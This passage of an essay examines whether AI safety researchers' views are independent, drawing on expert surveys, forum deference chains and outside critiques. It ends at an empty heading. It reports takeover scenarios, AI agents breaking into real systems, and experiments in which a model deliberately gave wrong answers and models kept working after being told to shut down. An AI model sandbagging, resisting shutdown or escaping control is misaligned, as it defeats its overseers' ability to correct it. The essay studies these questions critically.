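Average ratings may not show how divided these small groups were. Nine people rated the claim that tools for monitoring AI agents would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The published mean and variance imply that seven strongly agreed, one agreed and one was neutral. Seven people rated feature and circuit analysis, which traces how particular parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Four or five agreed that it would reduce the risk, two or three disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

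Feature and circuit analysis is a central part of interpretability, so researchers can disagree deeply about methods even in a popular field. The same survey found much more agreement on the value of checking whether interpretability methods work and of applying them. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area and asked them to rate areas in which they had expertise. This makes the agreement on evaluation less surprising, because people who have spent years on evaluations will tend to think that evaluations matter.

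Agreement is weaker when the question extends beyond technical work. Summit attendees could choose up to three areas they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. By contrast, 85% of people offered MATS places for summer 2026 had chosen empirical research.

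The summit's attendees and the newest fellows may still agree, because the summit question was about extra resources. An attendee could consider technical research the most important work and still think it has enough people. But fellows could easily mistake the abundance of technical projects for a sign of what the field most needs. One attendee complained that most fellowships serve as internship programmes for AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start organisations.

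Researchers don't agree about slowing AI development either. More than 60% of AE Studio's respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing it, but in 17 interviews from the same period, three people thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

### How a catastrophe would happen

Clarke and colleagues contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios were a hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over the world, a takeover by several influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of influence to systems with easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

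The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but few respondents considered the scenarios about equally likely. Just over half gave at least two of the options 5% or less, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or below, and a quarter answered 20% or above.

Clarke and colleagues' benchmark for this spread was complete polarisation, with respondents split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The typical answer would then have been about 28 percentage points from the average. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, about a third to two-thirds of the distance under complete polarisation. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

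The survey also covered changes in people's views, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Most had therefore moved away from the threat model that dominated early discussion. But they were answering from memory, and a shift that more than two-thirds of people make in the same direction can be a sign of correlated views. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous few years, and people may have read about them in the same few essays.

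*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, which McLean conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and let people answer in their own words. Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common answer. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, which was more opposition than McLean had expected. We can't treat the other eight as sceptics, because he didn't discuss every view with every person.

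The alternatives varied considerably. Daniel Filan imagined an AI economy that needs people less and less, until they end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems nobody can trust to follow social and legal rules would spread through banks and courts, and that people would stop trusting those institutions. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to.

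These people shared a profession but disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. Hadfield wants AI systems that can learn a society's rules, while Belrose wants powerful AI in as many hands as possible. The common-vocabulary hypothesis predicts this kind of disagreement. But McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the interviews probably overstate how much a typical group of researchers would disagree. They leave out some of the most pessimistic people, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Everyone he approached already accepted to some extent that AI threatens humanity's future.

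By 2026, the summit's attendees were paying more attention to what people might do with AI that obeys them. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The slight preference for fewer resources on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

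This consensus may come partly from a shared reading list. A commenter on the survey pointed out that the organisers had recommended some memos that well-known people had written about human takeovers, and that the survey then found support for the memos' conclusion. One of the people behind the survey replied that attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' recommendations, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The dates on the responses could help settle this. If early answers were as favourable as late ones, the memos can't have had much effect.

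The same commenter also thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct outlooks that the event might have missed, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee replied that about half of those groups had decent representation. The survey is therefore a better guide to the views of one influential circle than to those of the whole field.

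We can learn even less about the field from some 2026 EA Forum polls. The first round had a panel of 14, most of whom focused on s-risks, the possibility that AI will cause suffering on an enormous scale. One reader counted about five who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. The panel leaned towards prioritising s-risks over existential risks, while ordinary forum voters leaned the other way. The second round, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, has a panel of 15 with some of the same members. Its organisers had noticed that people had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood, much as AE Studio's respondents did.

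### How likely a catastrophe is, and when AGI will arrive

The summit's attendees disagreed widely about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. If the attendees had similar training, it did not lead them to similar estimates.

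But the lowest answer at the summit was 5%. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, so about half of them gave an estimate no higher than the lowest at the summit. The two questions weren't identical, since the summit's had a deadline of 2100 and wasn't limited to AI.

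A selection effect could easily explain this, since the organisers invited people who already worked on AI risk. A wide spread of views among them therefore doesn't show that the field considers the full range of reasonable opinion.

The attendees agreed much more closely on when AGI would arrive. They defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. A commenter noted that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of the answers to a question about full automation ranged from about 2045 to some time after 2120. The definitions differed, and AI had improved a lot in the meantime, but the difference in spread is very large.

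People who agreed on when AGI would arrive still disagreed about how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounted for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

### Newcomers and experienced researchers

The published results of these surveys don't compare graduates of different programmes, or people who took a course with those who didn't. The summit results separate people only by when they expect AGI. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of expertise, but each technical area received 16 or fewer ratings, so a breakdown by experience would have been nearly meaningless.

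The AE Studio survey is the most relevant to entrants, because only about 40% of its respondents had been in the field for two years or more. The disagreement over a pause and the mistaken guesses about peers therefore came from a group made up largely of newcomers. Some may have been in training when they answered, since respondents' organisations included MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Astra Fellowship. Berg and colleagues found that stricter inclusion rules didn't significantly change their main results, but this doesn't show whether beginners and veterans answered differently.

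The anonymised data are public, so someone else could compare how much answers vary among newcomers and among veterans. If training makes beginners think alike and experience later makes their views diverge, answers should vary less among people in their first two years. With about 75 newcomers and 50 veterans, the typical spread in one group would have to be roughly 30% larger than in the other to be distinguishable from chance. Even then, experience might not be the cause, because people who disagree with the field may leave it early, and the veterans took different courses or none at all.

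### Agreement that comes from public evidence

Researchers can also agree because they have seen the same events. All the completed surveys of safety researchers described here predate the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems, including Hugging Face's. A survey now might well find more researchers worried about loss of control, whatever their training.

Shared evidence doesn't always bring people closer together. Three researchers might put the chance that AI systems will escape human control at 10%, 25% and 50%. If they all consider the break-ins three times as likely in a world where this will happen as in one where it won't, their odds triple and their estimates rise to 25%, 50% and 75%. The gap between the highest and lowest grows from 40 points to 50. If all three ended up at 50% instead, they would have needed some other reason to converge, such as discussion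 or a shared view of the right answer.

People may interpret the same incident differently. One reader might see an AI system slipping out of human control, while another sees a company that ran a dangerous test with poor security. Newcomers who take BlueDot's AGI Strategy course will learn about the Hugging Face incident together with an interpretation of it, so it would be hard to tell from a later survey whether the incident or the interpretation shaped their views.

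Comparing course graduates with outsiders would help separate the effect of the news from the effect of the course. Suppose that after the incidents, the average estimate of the chance of loss of control rises by 15 points among recent graduates and by 14 points among computer security engineers who never took a course. Then the news probably caused most of the change. If the engineers' average rises by only 3 points, the graduates may have learned to interpret the news in a particular way. Their interpretation might be right, since a course can teach people to notice things that others miss.

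Public evidence gives people a good reason to agree but, as with the jurors and the planted fingerprints, it doesn't make their opinions independent.

### Disagreement within a shared list of dangers

Wide disagreement isn't proof of independent judgment either, because researchers who argue fiercely about the odds may all be working from the same list of possibilities without having questioned it. Ruth, Tomas and another invented graduate, Priya, took the same course, which covered three ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Each assumes that a catastrophe has happened and divides 100% among the possible causes.

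| | Deceptive AI takes over | People gradually lose influence | Terrorists misuse AI | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Tomas | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Priya | 15% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Average | 32% | 32% | 32% | 5% |

On each of the three named causes, the highest and lowest answers are 60 points apart. The typical answer is about 26 points from the average, a wider spread than Clarke and colleagues found for any scenario among real researchers. Anyone watching these three argue would conclude that their course had let them think for themselves.

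The researchers nevertheless agree exactly on the last column, and none of them has thought about it for long. Suppose the course never mentioned that a government could use obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove, and that this risk actually accounts for 30% of the danger. A funder who divides $10 million according to the average answers will spend at most $500,000 on it, instead of the $3 million that would match its share of the danger.

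The researchers Clarke and colleagues surveyed in 2020 were more cautious than this. Their median for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any of the five named ones, so many of them knew the list was incomplete. Some described additional scenarios, most of which nobody had written about publicly. But the 2020 survey had no separate option for people using AI to seize power, which would have fallen under misuse or war, so respondents couldn't show how seriously they took that particular danger. The 2026 summit survey made it a separate category, which attracted the strongest support for more resources.

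O'Brien and colleagues' priorities survey listed areas under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, including ways to reduce the concentration of power. None of these areas appears in the final ranking because too few respondents rated them, so their absence doesn't show that experts consider this work unimportant.

Survey designers can reduce the problem by asking an open question before they show any options, as McLean did. Hadfield raised her fear of a collapse in trust because McLean let her describe the catastrophe herself. In a survey with five fixed scenarios, she might have had to choose "other", and nobody would have known what she meant unless she wrote it in.

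## Online forums and deference to prominent researchers

Ruth, the invented entrant, had read a dozen LessWrong posts before she signed up for a course, and she will probably keep reading the forum after her fellowship ends. Readers' votes, moderators' choices and other people's links shape what she sees there, rather than a syllabus, so a forum could make its readers think alike even though anyone can write on it. But she also sees people disagree in public, which a reading list seldom offers.

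### How posts and people gain attention

An early vote can affect how many people see a comment. In November 2025, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time LessWrong writer, criticised part of *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Dai's comment got 31 points from 15 votes, because some votes count for more than others. Another reader cited the score as a sign that people valued the criticism. Dai doubted this. Someone had given the comment a strong upvote almost immediately, which put it on the front page, and people may have voted for it there without following the discussion. The 15 votes may have reflected far fewer than 15 separate judgments, as in an information cascade.

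Other posts become standard reading because people keep linking to them. LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* sent newcomers to highlights from the Sequences (Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning) and to recent posts that the site's moderators had singled out. Writers also link to older posts to avoid repeating an argument. In August 2026, someone on the EA Forum was still linking to *Dangers of deference*, an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen. This saves time, but many newcomers then learn an argument from the same person in the same words.

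A recommendation can also stay posted after no one still thinks it is a good one. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommended four series of posts. Christiano wrote one and Ngo another, so a newcomer who also took the 2022 course would have heard from both of them twice. One reader found the list in late 2021, took it literally, and began with the first item, a series on the mathematics of agents that are part of the world they reason about. They found it a confusing introduction and didn't realise at first that there was anything else important to read beyond the four series. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. An administrator agreed that it needed updating and offered to use any paragraph someone sent in.

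Personal trust matters most on the Alignment Forum. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. A job in alignment research wasn't enough to qualify for membership, and several existing members had to be excited about a candidate's work. In the discussion *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator planned to read a candidate's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to explain what sort of comment would pass. Another member said they promoted posts haphazardly, and had perhaps never promoted one they didn't know about before it appeared.

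One researcher applied three times to join the Alignment Forum and got an answer only through a personal contact. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the researcher warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club and said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier. An administrator replied that members act as curators, and that nearly all the researchers consulted beforehand had refused to take part in an open forum because the quality would be too low. Both points are reasonable, but a group that admits people whose work it already likes will tend to preserve its idea of good work, whether or not that idea is right.

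This affects what gets noticed more than what people can say. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, reviewers decide on a non-member's submission within three days and explain any rejection in at least a sentence. Whatever they decide, the post goes up on LessWrong immediately, and anyone can discuss it.

### How forum users test a popular view

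Forum users can also question the assumptions behind a popular estimate. In 2020 Cotra published a long report on when AI would transform the world. She compared the computing power needed to train such an AI with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and estimated when someone would be able to afford it. Her median was around 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030.

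Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, arguing that if the same framework can produce a forecast of 2030 or 2050, forecasters may be starting with a hunch and then choosing inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his hunch, though he admitted it was hard to be sure.

This dispute fits the common-vocabulary hypothesis well. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates differed by about 20 years, but because they shared a model, they could say which inputs they disagreed about. They would also share any mistake in the model's structure. If computing power matters much less than the model assumes, both dates could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody could tell from the 20-year gap between them.

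Less prominent people can join these discussions too. In the LessWrong comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post by Sam Clarke, one reader described spending a couple of days gathering data and building a simpler model, which seemed to fit past progress. Another reader agreed that it fitted the past better than Cotra's model, but defended Cotra's as the best available by other standards. They added that the simpler model's creator shouldn't be satisfied with this agreement, having made so little effort to argue for the model. A newcomer who read the exchange would have learned that someone could challenge a famous forecast after a few days' work, and that people may agree with a claim without having been given good reasons for it.

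Stated probabilities help because they show how uncertain a forecaster is, which people often forget when they repeat a view. *AI 2027* got its title from Kokotajlo's median date when he and his colleagues began writing. His median had moved to 2028 before they finished, but changing the nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work. He later gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Someone who knew only the title might think he was confident about a single year.

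LessWrong authors can also limit public criticism by barring particular people from commenting on their posts. Benson-Tilsen barred Dai after their exchange, accusing him of negligent reading, but later withdrew the accusation as unfair. Dai could still write his own posts, but readers of Benson-Tilsen's next post would be less likely to see Dai's objections.

Forum users may also converge by dismissing the same outsiders. One commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference", giving the example of people who react to critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus by becoming more sure that AGI is near. In a later debate, a forum user argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should count for almost nothing because they had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Another replied that their record was only one consideration among several, and that it was partly circular to dismiss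 their reasoning by the standards of the people they disagreed with. The first user accepted that he was using his own views to judge theirs, but thought this was a legitimate way to decide whose arguments were good. Even if it is, forum users who all do this from the same initial views will rule out the same critics.

### A chain of deference

Clarke wrote his post because he suspected that few people who gave a date for AGI had worked it out themselves. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's date as an independent impression (a belief based on a person's own assessment of the arguments), when all of these dates might come from the same ten or so people.

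Suppose Nadia, a forecaster, spends a year on a model and concludes that there is a 60% chance of AGI before 2040. Five researchers adopt her figure and mention it in posts and talks. Four newcomers then adopt it from each of the five, without knowing where it came from. A visitor who asks all 26 people finds that they agree, although only Nadia has examined the question.

A commenter on Clarke's post cited a rule that you can update on another person's probability by multiplying your odds by theirs. The rule works if their opinion adds evidence you didn't already have. Nadia's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, so a visitor with no opinion, who starts at even odds, should end up at 60% after talking to her. If the visitor applied the rule to all 26 people, her odds would be 1.5²⁶, or about 38,000 to 1. She would be almost certain, although Nadia, the only person who has studied the question,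 puts the probability at 60%.

Nadia then finds a mistake in her model and lowers her figure to 30%. Two of the five researchers hear about the correction and tell their followers, but the other three miss it. Now 11 people say 30% and 15 say 60%, so a survey would find a majority for a figure Nadia has abandoned. It would also appear to show a healthy debate between two schools of thought, even though both figures came from Nadia.

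Real chains are harder to spot, because people round numbers and adjust them slightly. If Nadia's followers had said 55%, 60% and 65%, it would have looked as if they had made separate estimates and roughly agreed. A newcomer also can't tell from the figure whether the five researchers checked Nadia's model before adopting it.

Another commenter on Clarke's post described tracing a chain like this in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, though the commenter had since forgotten what it was. Hassabis was well placed to know, and the people who repeated his prediction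 were right, but their agreement added no evidence beyond his own view.

### Whom forum users followed in 2022

Clarke's post also invited readers to take a survey, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong did so in October 2022. They named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves (meaning their own independent impressions) and Cotra. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each mentioned at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list.

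Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, also tried a weighted count, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed only a little, and the leading names stayed the same, although weighting can reverse a ranking. For example, a forecaster whom 10 people put first would lose a simple count to one whom 20 people put third, but would win the weighted count by 30 points to 20.

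They then grouped people whose views relied on similar assumptions.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Own view | The respondent |
| Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano, and Cotra's report |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yudkowsky and the institute |
| Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo alone |
| Everyone else | All other people and sources |

Three of the five people whom respondents named most often therefore belong to one group. The five may have had even more in common than this suggests, because Kokotajlo is in a group of his own although he reached his date by adjusting Cotra's model. Entrants could also follow Cotra without naming her. Karnofsky summarised her report for the first week of Ngo's 2022 course, so graduates who named him, or who named themselves after thinking about his summary, might have been relying on her estimate.

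Clarke was surprised by how many respondents named themselves, and by the variety of other people they named. He suspected that some of the people further down the list deferred to Cotra or others near the top. If so, there was more deference than the answers showed. He also concluded that someone could shift the community's beliefs more than he had expected just by talking to many people about when AGI will arrive.

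Forum users may have deferred to Cotra because her work was the best available. The team at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed the main forecasts at around the same time and also found hers the most compelling of those that modelled how AI would develop. Among forecasts that relied on expert judgment, the team preferred one by Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. Even if forum users had good reason to follow Cotra, their answers still wouldn't count as dozens of independent estimates.

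The survey has serious weaknesses, most of which Clarke acknowledged. Respondents chose to take part, and they found the survey through a post that criticised people for deferring without saying so. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra could have given the same answer as someone who relied on her slightly more than on two others. They also gave no reasons. The survey didn't ask when they had come to consider AI risk important, though Clarke agreed with a reader that this would have been interesting, so we can't separate newcomers from people who had followed the subject for a decade.

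The survey's results are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have repeated it, and most of the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit expected AGI much sooner than Cotra had in 2020. If the leaders had also named their main sources, we could tell whether they agreed closely on the date because many of them had weighed the same public evidence or because they had followed a few popular forecasters.

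### Saying whom you follow

Clarke's remedy was for people to be open about their deference. Instead of just giving a date, someone might say that she had spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model but hadn't checked its assumptions. Benson-Tilsen made a similar case three years later in *The problem of graceful deference*. When people asked him why he worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice, he used to give a series of technical reasons. He wishes he had said in 2016, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting". The technical reasons were also true, but they made it sound as if he had chosen the problem by working through them.

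Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI, but thinks deferring to him did harm. In his view, people who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He thinks something similar is now happening with the belief that AGI will arrive within a decade, which he considers overconfident and less widely held than it seems. He accepts that people will defer, because nobody can become an expert on every important question. But if they say they believe something because Alice does, a critic can argue with Alice and check whether she really believes it. In Nadia's case, anyone who knew where the 60% came from could have found the correction.

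One reader worried that this would weaken discussion, since people learn more when someone who holds a position defends it with the best available arguments. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and suggested that people give both the cause of their belief and the best argument for it. Ruth could do this at a seminar by saying that she expects AGI by 2035 mainly because her mentor does, and that she finds the recent rate of progress the most persuasive argument. Her listeners would then know not to treat her view as independent of her mentor's, and they could still examine the argument.

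Dai objected that much of this deference was avoidable. He listed judgments by Yudkowsky that he had considered mistaken at the time, including the belief that a small, safety-minded team could win a race to build AGI, and a focus on misaligned takeover to the neglect of other dangers. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing in a very confident style and not discouraging people from deferring to him. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first.

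Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions could take a whole career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was "just a kid" starting out. Between about 2016 and 2019, he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai later accepted that he had partly misread the post as a defence of deferring to Yudkowsky.

They still disagreed about how much a beginner can reasonably investigate, and the answer probably depends on the question. In her first year, Ruth can't form well-founded opinions on the date of AGI, the difficulty of alignment and the politics of an international pause, but she can spend a month investigating the assumption her research project depends on most. Dai's criticism has more force against people who have had ten years to look into the field's overall direction and still defer to others about it.

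Other forum users have tried to separate their own assessments from beliefs that take other people's views into account. One AI safety researcher estimated about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and about a 50% chance within five. He said he gave figures close to his own assessment to avoid starting a chain of deference, and that accounting for other people's views would make his forecast slightly later and more uncertain. But he added that he couldn't fully separate the two, because he had formed his own assessment by talking to a wide range of people.

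### Forming a view as a newcomer

In 2026 a LessWrong user described nearly giving up on having an opinion. The newcomer saw little chance of improving on the well-known forecasters, who were smarter, better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the subject. But the forecasters disagreed, and the newcomer couldn't tell which of them was right, so he or she half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose one and planning a career around that person's forecast.

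The die would at least prevent everyone from following the same person. If 60 newcomers rolled it, about ten would follow each of six forecasters, and the field would keep a range of plans. But the 60 would add no evidence about which forecaster was right. They would also struggle to respond to events, because without knowing the reasons for the date they had adopted, they wouldn't know what should change it.

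This last problem was one of the newcomer's reasons for rejecting the idea. Another was that the value of surveys and prediction markets is limited by how independent their participants are. The newcomer also thought that someone who doesn't understand why the experts hold their views will find it hard to do useful work. The alternative was to spend less time on whom to trust and more on how AI systems work and what the forecasters' arguments are. It didn't involve working out a date from nothing, which the newcomer thought nobody was seriously proposing.

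The newcomer also noticed that choosing which expert to trust takes judgment. Someone might trust superforecasters for their record of accurate predictions, or the heads of AI companies for their inside information. For most entrants, the course and the forum have already narrowed this choice by making some experts familiar and leaving others out.

### Whether new views need a group of their own

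People may not be able to hold an unusual opinion through individual effort alone when those around them constantly push against it. In 2025 another LessWrong writer argued that views on AGI seemed "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through friendships and popular essays. The writer proposed more intellectual groups, each with its own thinkers and basic assumptions, so that members could develop an idea without defending its foundations every time.

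The main example was Epoch, where people tended to expect AGI later than most of the field did, and to be more optimistic about alignment and more worried about excessive regulation. They didn't seem to mind that many others, including the writer, disagreed. A reader replied that these positions weren't new, since Epoch had mostly taken different sides on questions that came from Yudkowsky's circle. Epoch is therefore good evidence that people can reach different conclusions within the field's usual framing, but weaker evidence that they can escape it.

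A separate group can also put pressure on its members. One commenter recalled mentioning a fairly early date for AGI to someone at Epoch and getting a response that felt more like disgust than curiosity. A member of Epoch disputed this description of its culture and pointed out that he had moved towards an earlier date himself a few years before. Others in the discussion dismissed Epoch, and one found it hard to respect a research group that was "so obviously wrong" about its main subject. A newcomer to the field who privately agreed with Epoch might have read that and kept quiet.

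Epoch's members aren't independent of one another either, but their errors should differ somewhat from everyone else's, so even a small group like it could add useful information. Such a group would also give new researchers who doubt the usual view somewhere to work, so fewer would leave the field.

### What people can report about their own deference

First-person accounts are good evidence that deference happens. Benson-Tilsen has no obvious reason to invent a story in which he followed Yudkowsky's lead, and the commenter who traced a prediction to Hassabis questioned people at several points along the chain. Such accounts also suggest which influences to investigate. But people usually write them because something about their own beliefs seemed wrong to them, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how many entrants defer.

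People may also be mistaken about where their own views come from. One respondent to Clarke's survey later thought they had probably listed their own view as a source. Looking back, they believed they had instead had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They found that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them heavily, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time.

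Other readers of the results suspected that respondents had exaggerated their independence, because people on these forums admire those who have worked out their own views. Anonymity wouldn't fully solve this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. Someone might also understate their independence, describing a carefully considered belief as mere deference in order to seem modest on a forum where people respect candour.

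Learning from someone is also hard to distinguish from deferring to them. Clarke thought that a person who finds an argument convincing and adopts its conclusion isn't deferring. One of his readers replied that people often think technical reasons persuaded them when it was really the person giving those reasons. Speakers also usually filter the reasons they give, and may leave out counterarguments they know. After the same conversation with the same mentor, one entrant might honestly report deference and another might honestly report an independent impression.

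Even a well-documented forecast can be hard to trace to its sources. Kokotajlo has said that his forecasts built directly on Cotra's work, but another LessWrong writer who knows his models insists that the forecasts obviously didn't. If informed people can't agree about the origins of a published forecast, Ruth probably can't say how much of her 20% estimate came from a forum post she read a year ago.

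Researchers could learn more by watching how others respond when a prominent forecaster changes her mind, as Cotra did about two years after her report, when she moved her date earlier. Suppose a forecaster moves her median ten years earlier. Over the next few months, people who say they follow her move theirs earlier by eight years on average, people who say they rely on their own judgment by five, and machine learning researchers who don't read the forums by one. Many of the self-described independent thinkers would then seem to be following her, directly or through others, though they might instead have noticed the same new evidence she did. A researcher could test this by showing the same forecast, with the same reasons, to two randomly chosen groups of forum users and telling only one group whose forecast it was.

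## Outside studies of the AI safety community

New researchers may be unable to say where their opinions came from, but anyone can look up who funds their fellowships, where they publish and who their co-authors are. Several researchers and journalists have used such evidence to argue that AI safety is a closed community. They studied how the field is organised rather than how entrants' beliefs change, so their findings are relevant to the common-judgment hypothesis only if close ties make people think alike.

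### Career advice, forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University published one of these studies in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to humanity's survival have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined student much like Ruth. The student joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and goes to work for a company that builds language models.

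A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities that Ahmed and her colleagues examined: online community-building (through career advice and forums), forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that the field's recruitment and its research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon might lead a student to seek career advice. The adviser might then suggest a fellowship, where the student writes a paper that a later forecaster cites.

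Career advice and forums matter most for entrants, because people come across them before they know enough to judge what they read. Newcomers learn what counts as a contribution from the example of research papers. Prizes can draw them towards a question a funder has chosen, though a funder can also offer a prize for the best argument against its own position.

Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community develops and sustains itself. Their approach is useful for learning how an idea reaches newcomers but poorly suited to measuring how many accept it. In a study of shared practices, even a dispute like Cotra and Kokotajlo's over dates would look like evidence of a common culture. The study also largely left out the neighbouring field of AI ethics, so we can't tell from it which of these practices are peculiar to AI safety. Some are also found in economics, which has career advisers, unreviewed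 working papers and prizes.

The paper appeared in the special issue *Ideologies of AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed discussed the issue with its editors and another contributor in Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Critics of a field can also share readings and friends, so agreement among several critical papers from one special issue should be given less weight, just as agreement among several graduates of one course should.

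### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Research on ape language began with great excitement. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. But when Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting them without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

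Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They added that a small set of overlapping authors, from a tight-knit community that expected AGI soon, had written most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme, and they warned of "groupthink".

They gave no figures for the overlap, but their reference list supports the point. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research co-wrote three of the papers they cite, and one other researcher worked on four more. A new researcher who read all seven might think seven separate teams had reached similar conclusions.

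The history of ape language research is much weaker evidence that overlapping authors cause mistakes. The Gardners, Terrace and others ran separate projects with different animals but still made similar mistakes, because they all relied on what hopeful people thought they saw an animal do. A field could break up every group of co-authors and keep the same error if everyone kept using the same method. The person who exposed the error was also an insider who had wanted the project to succeed.

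Papers that share an author can differ in quality. Summerfield and colleagues criticised one paper for its weak controls and praised another for defining deception carefully, though the same researcher co-wrote both.

Summerfield and colleagues' detailed criticisms are more useful to a newcomer than the warning about groupthink. In one experiment, a model gave wrong answers to certain questions after researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other experiments, a model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing whether a model wavers in the same way when it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If it does, the original result may seem alarming only because the scenario involved a shutdown. New researchers who take BlueDot's 2026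 technical course already encounter a similar doubt in its core readings.

The critique didn't come from complete outsiders either. Its writers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has supplied guest speakers to ARENA. They thanked Geoffrey Irving for comments on a draft, and Irving co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, a core reading in Ngo's 2022 syllabus. Their paper is therefore some evidence that people close to the field will criticise its best-known results in public.

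### How a criticised researcher replied

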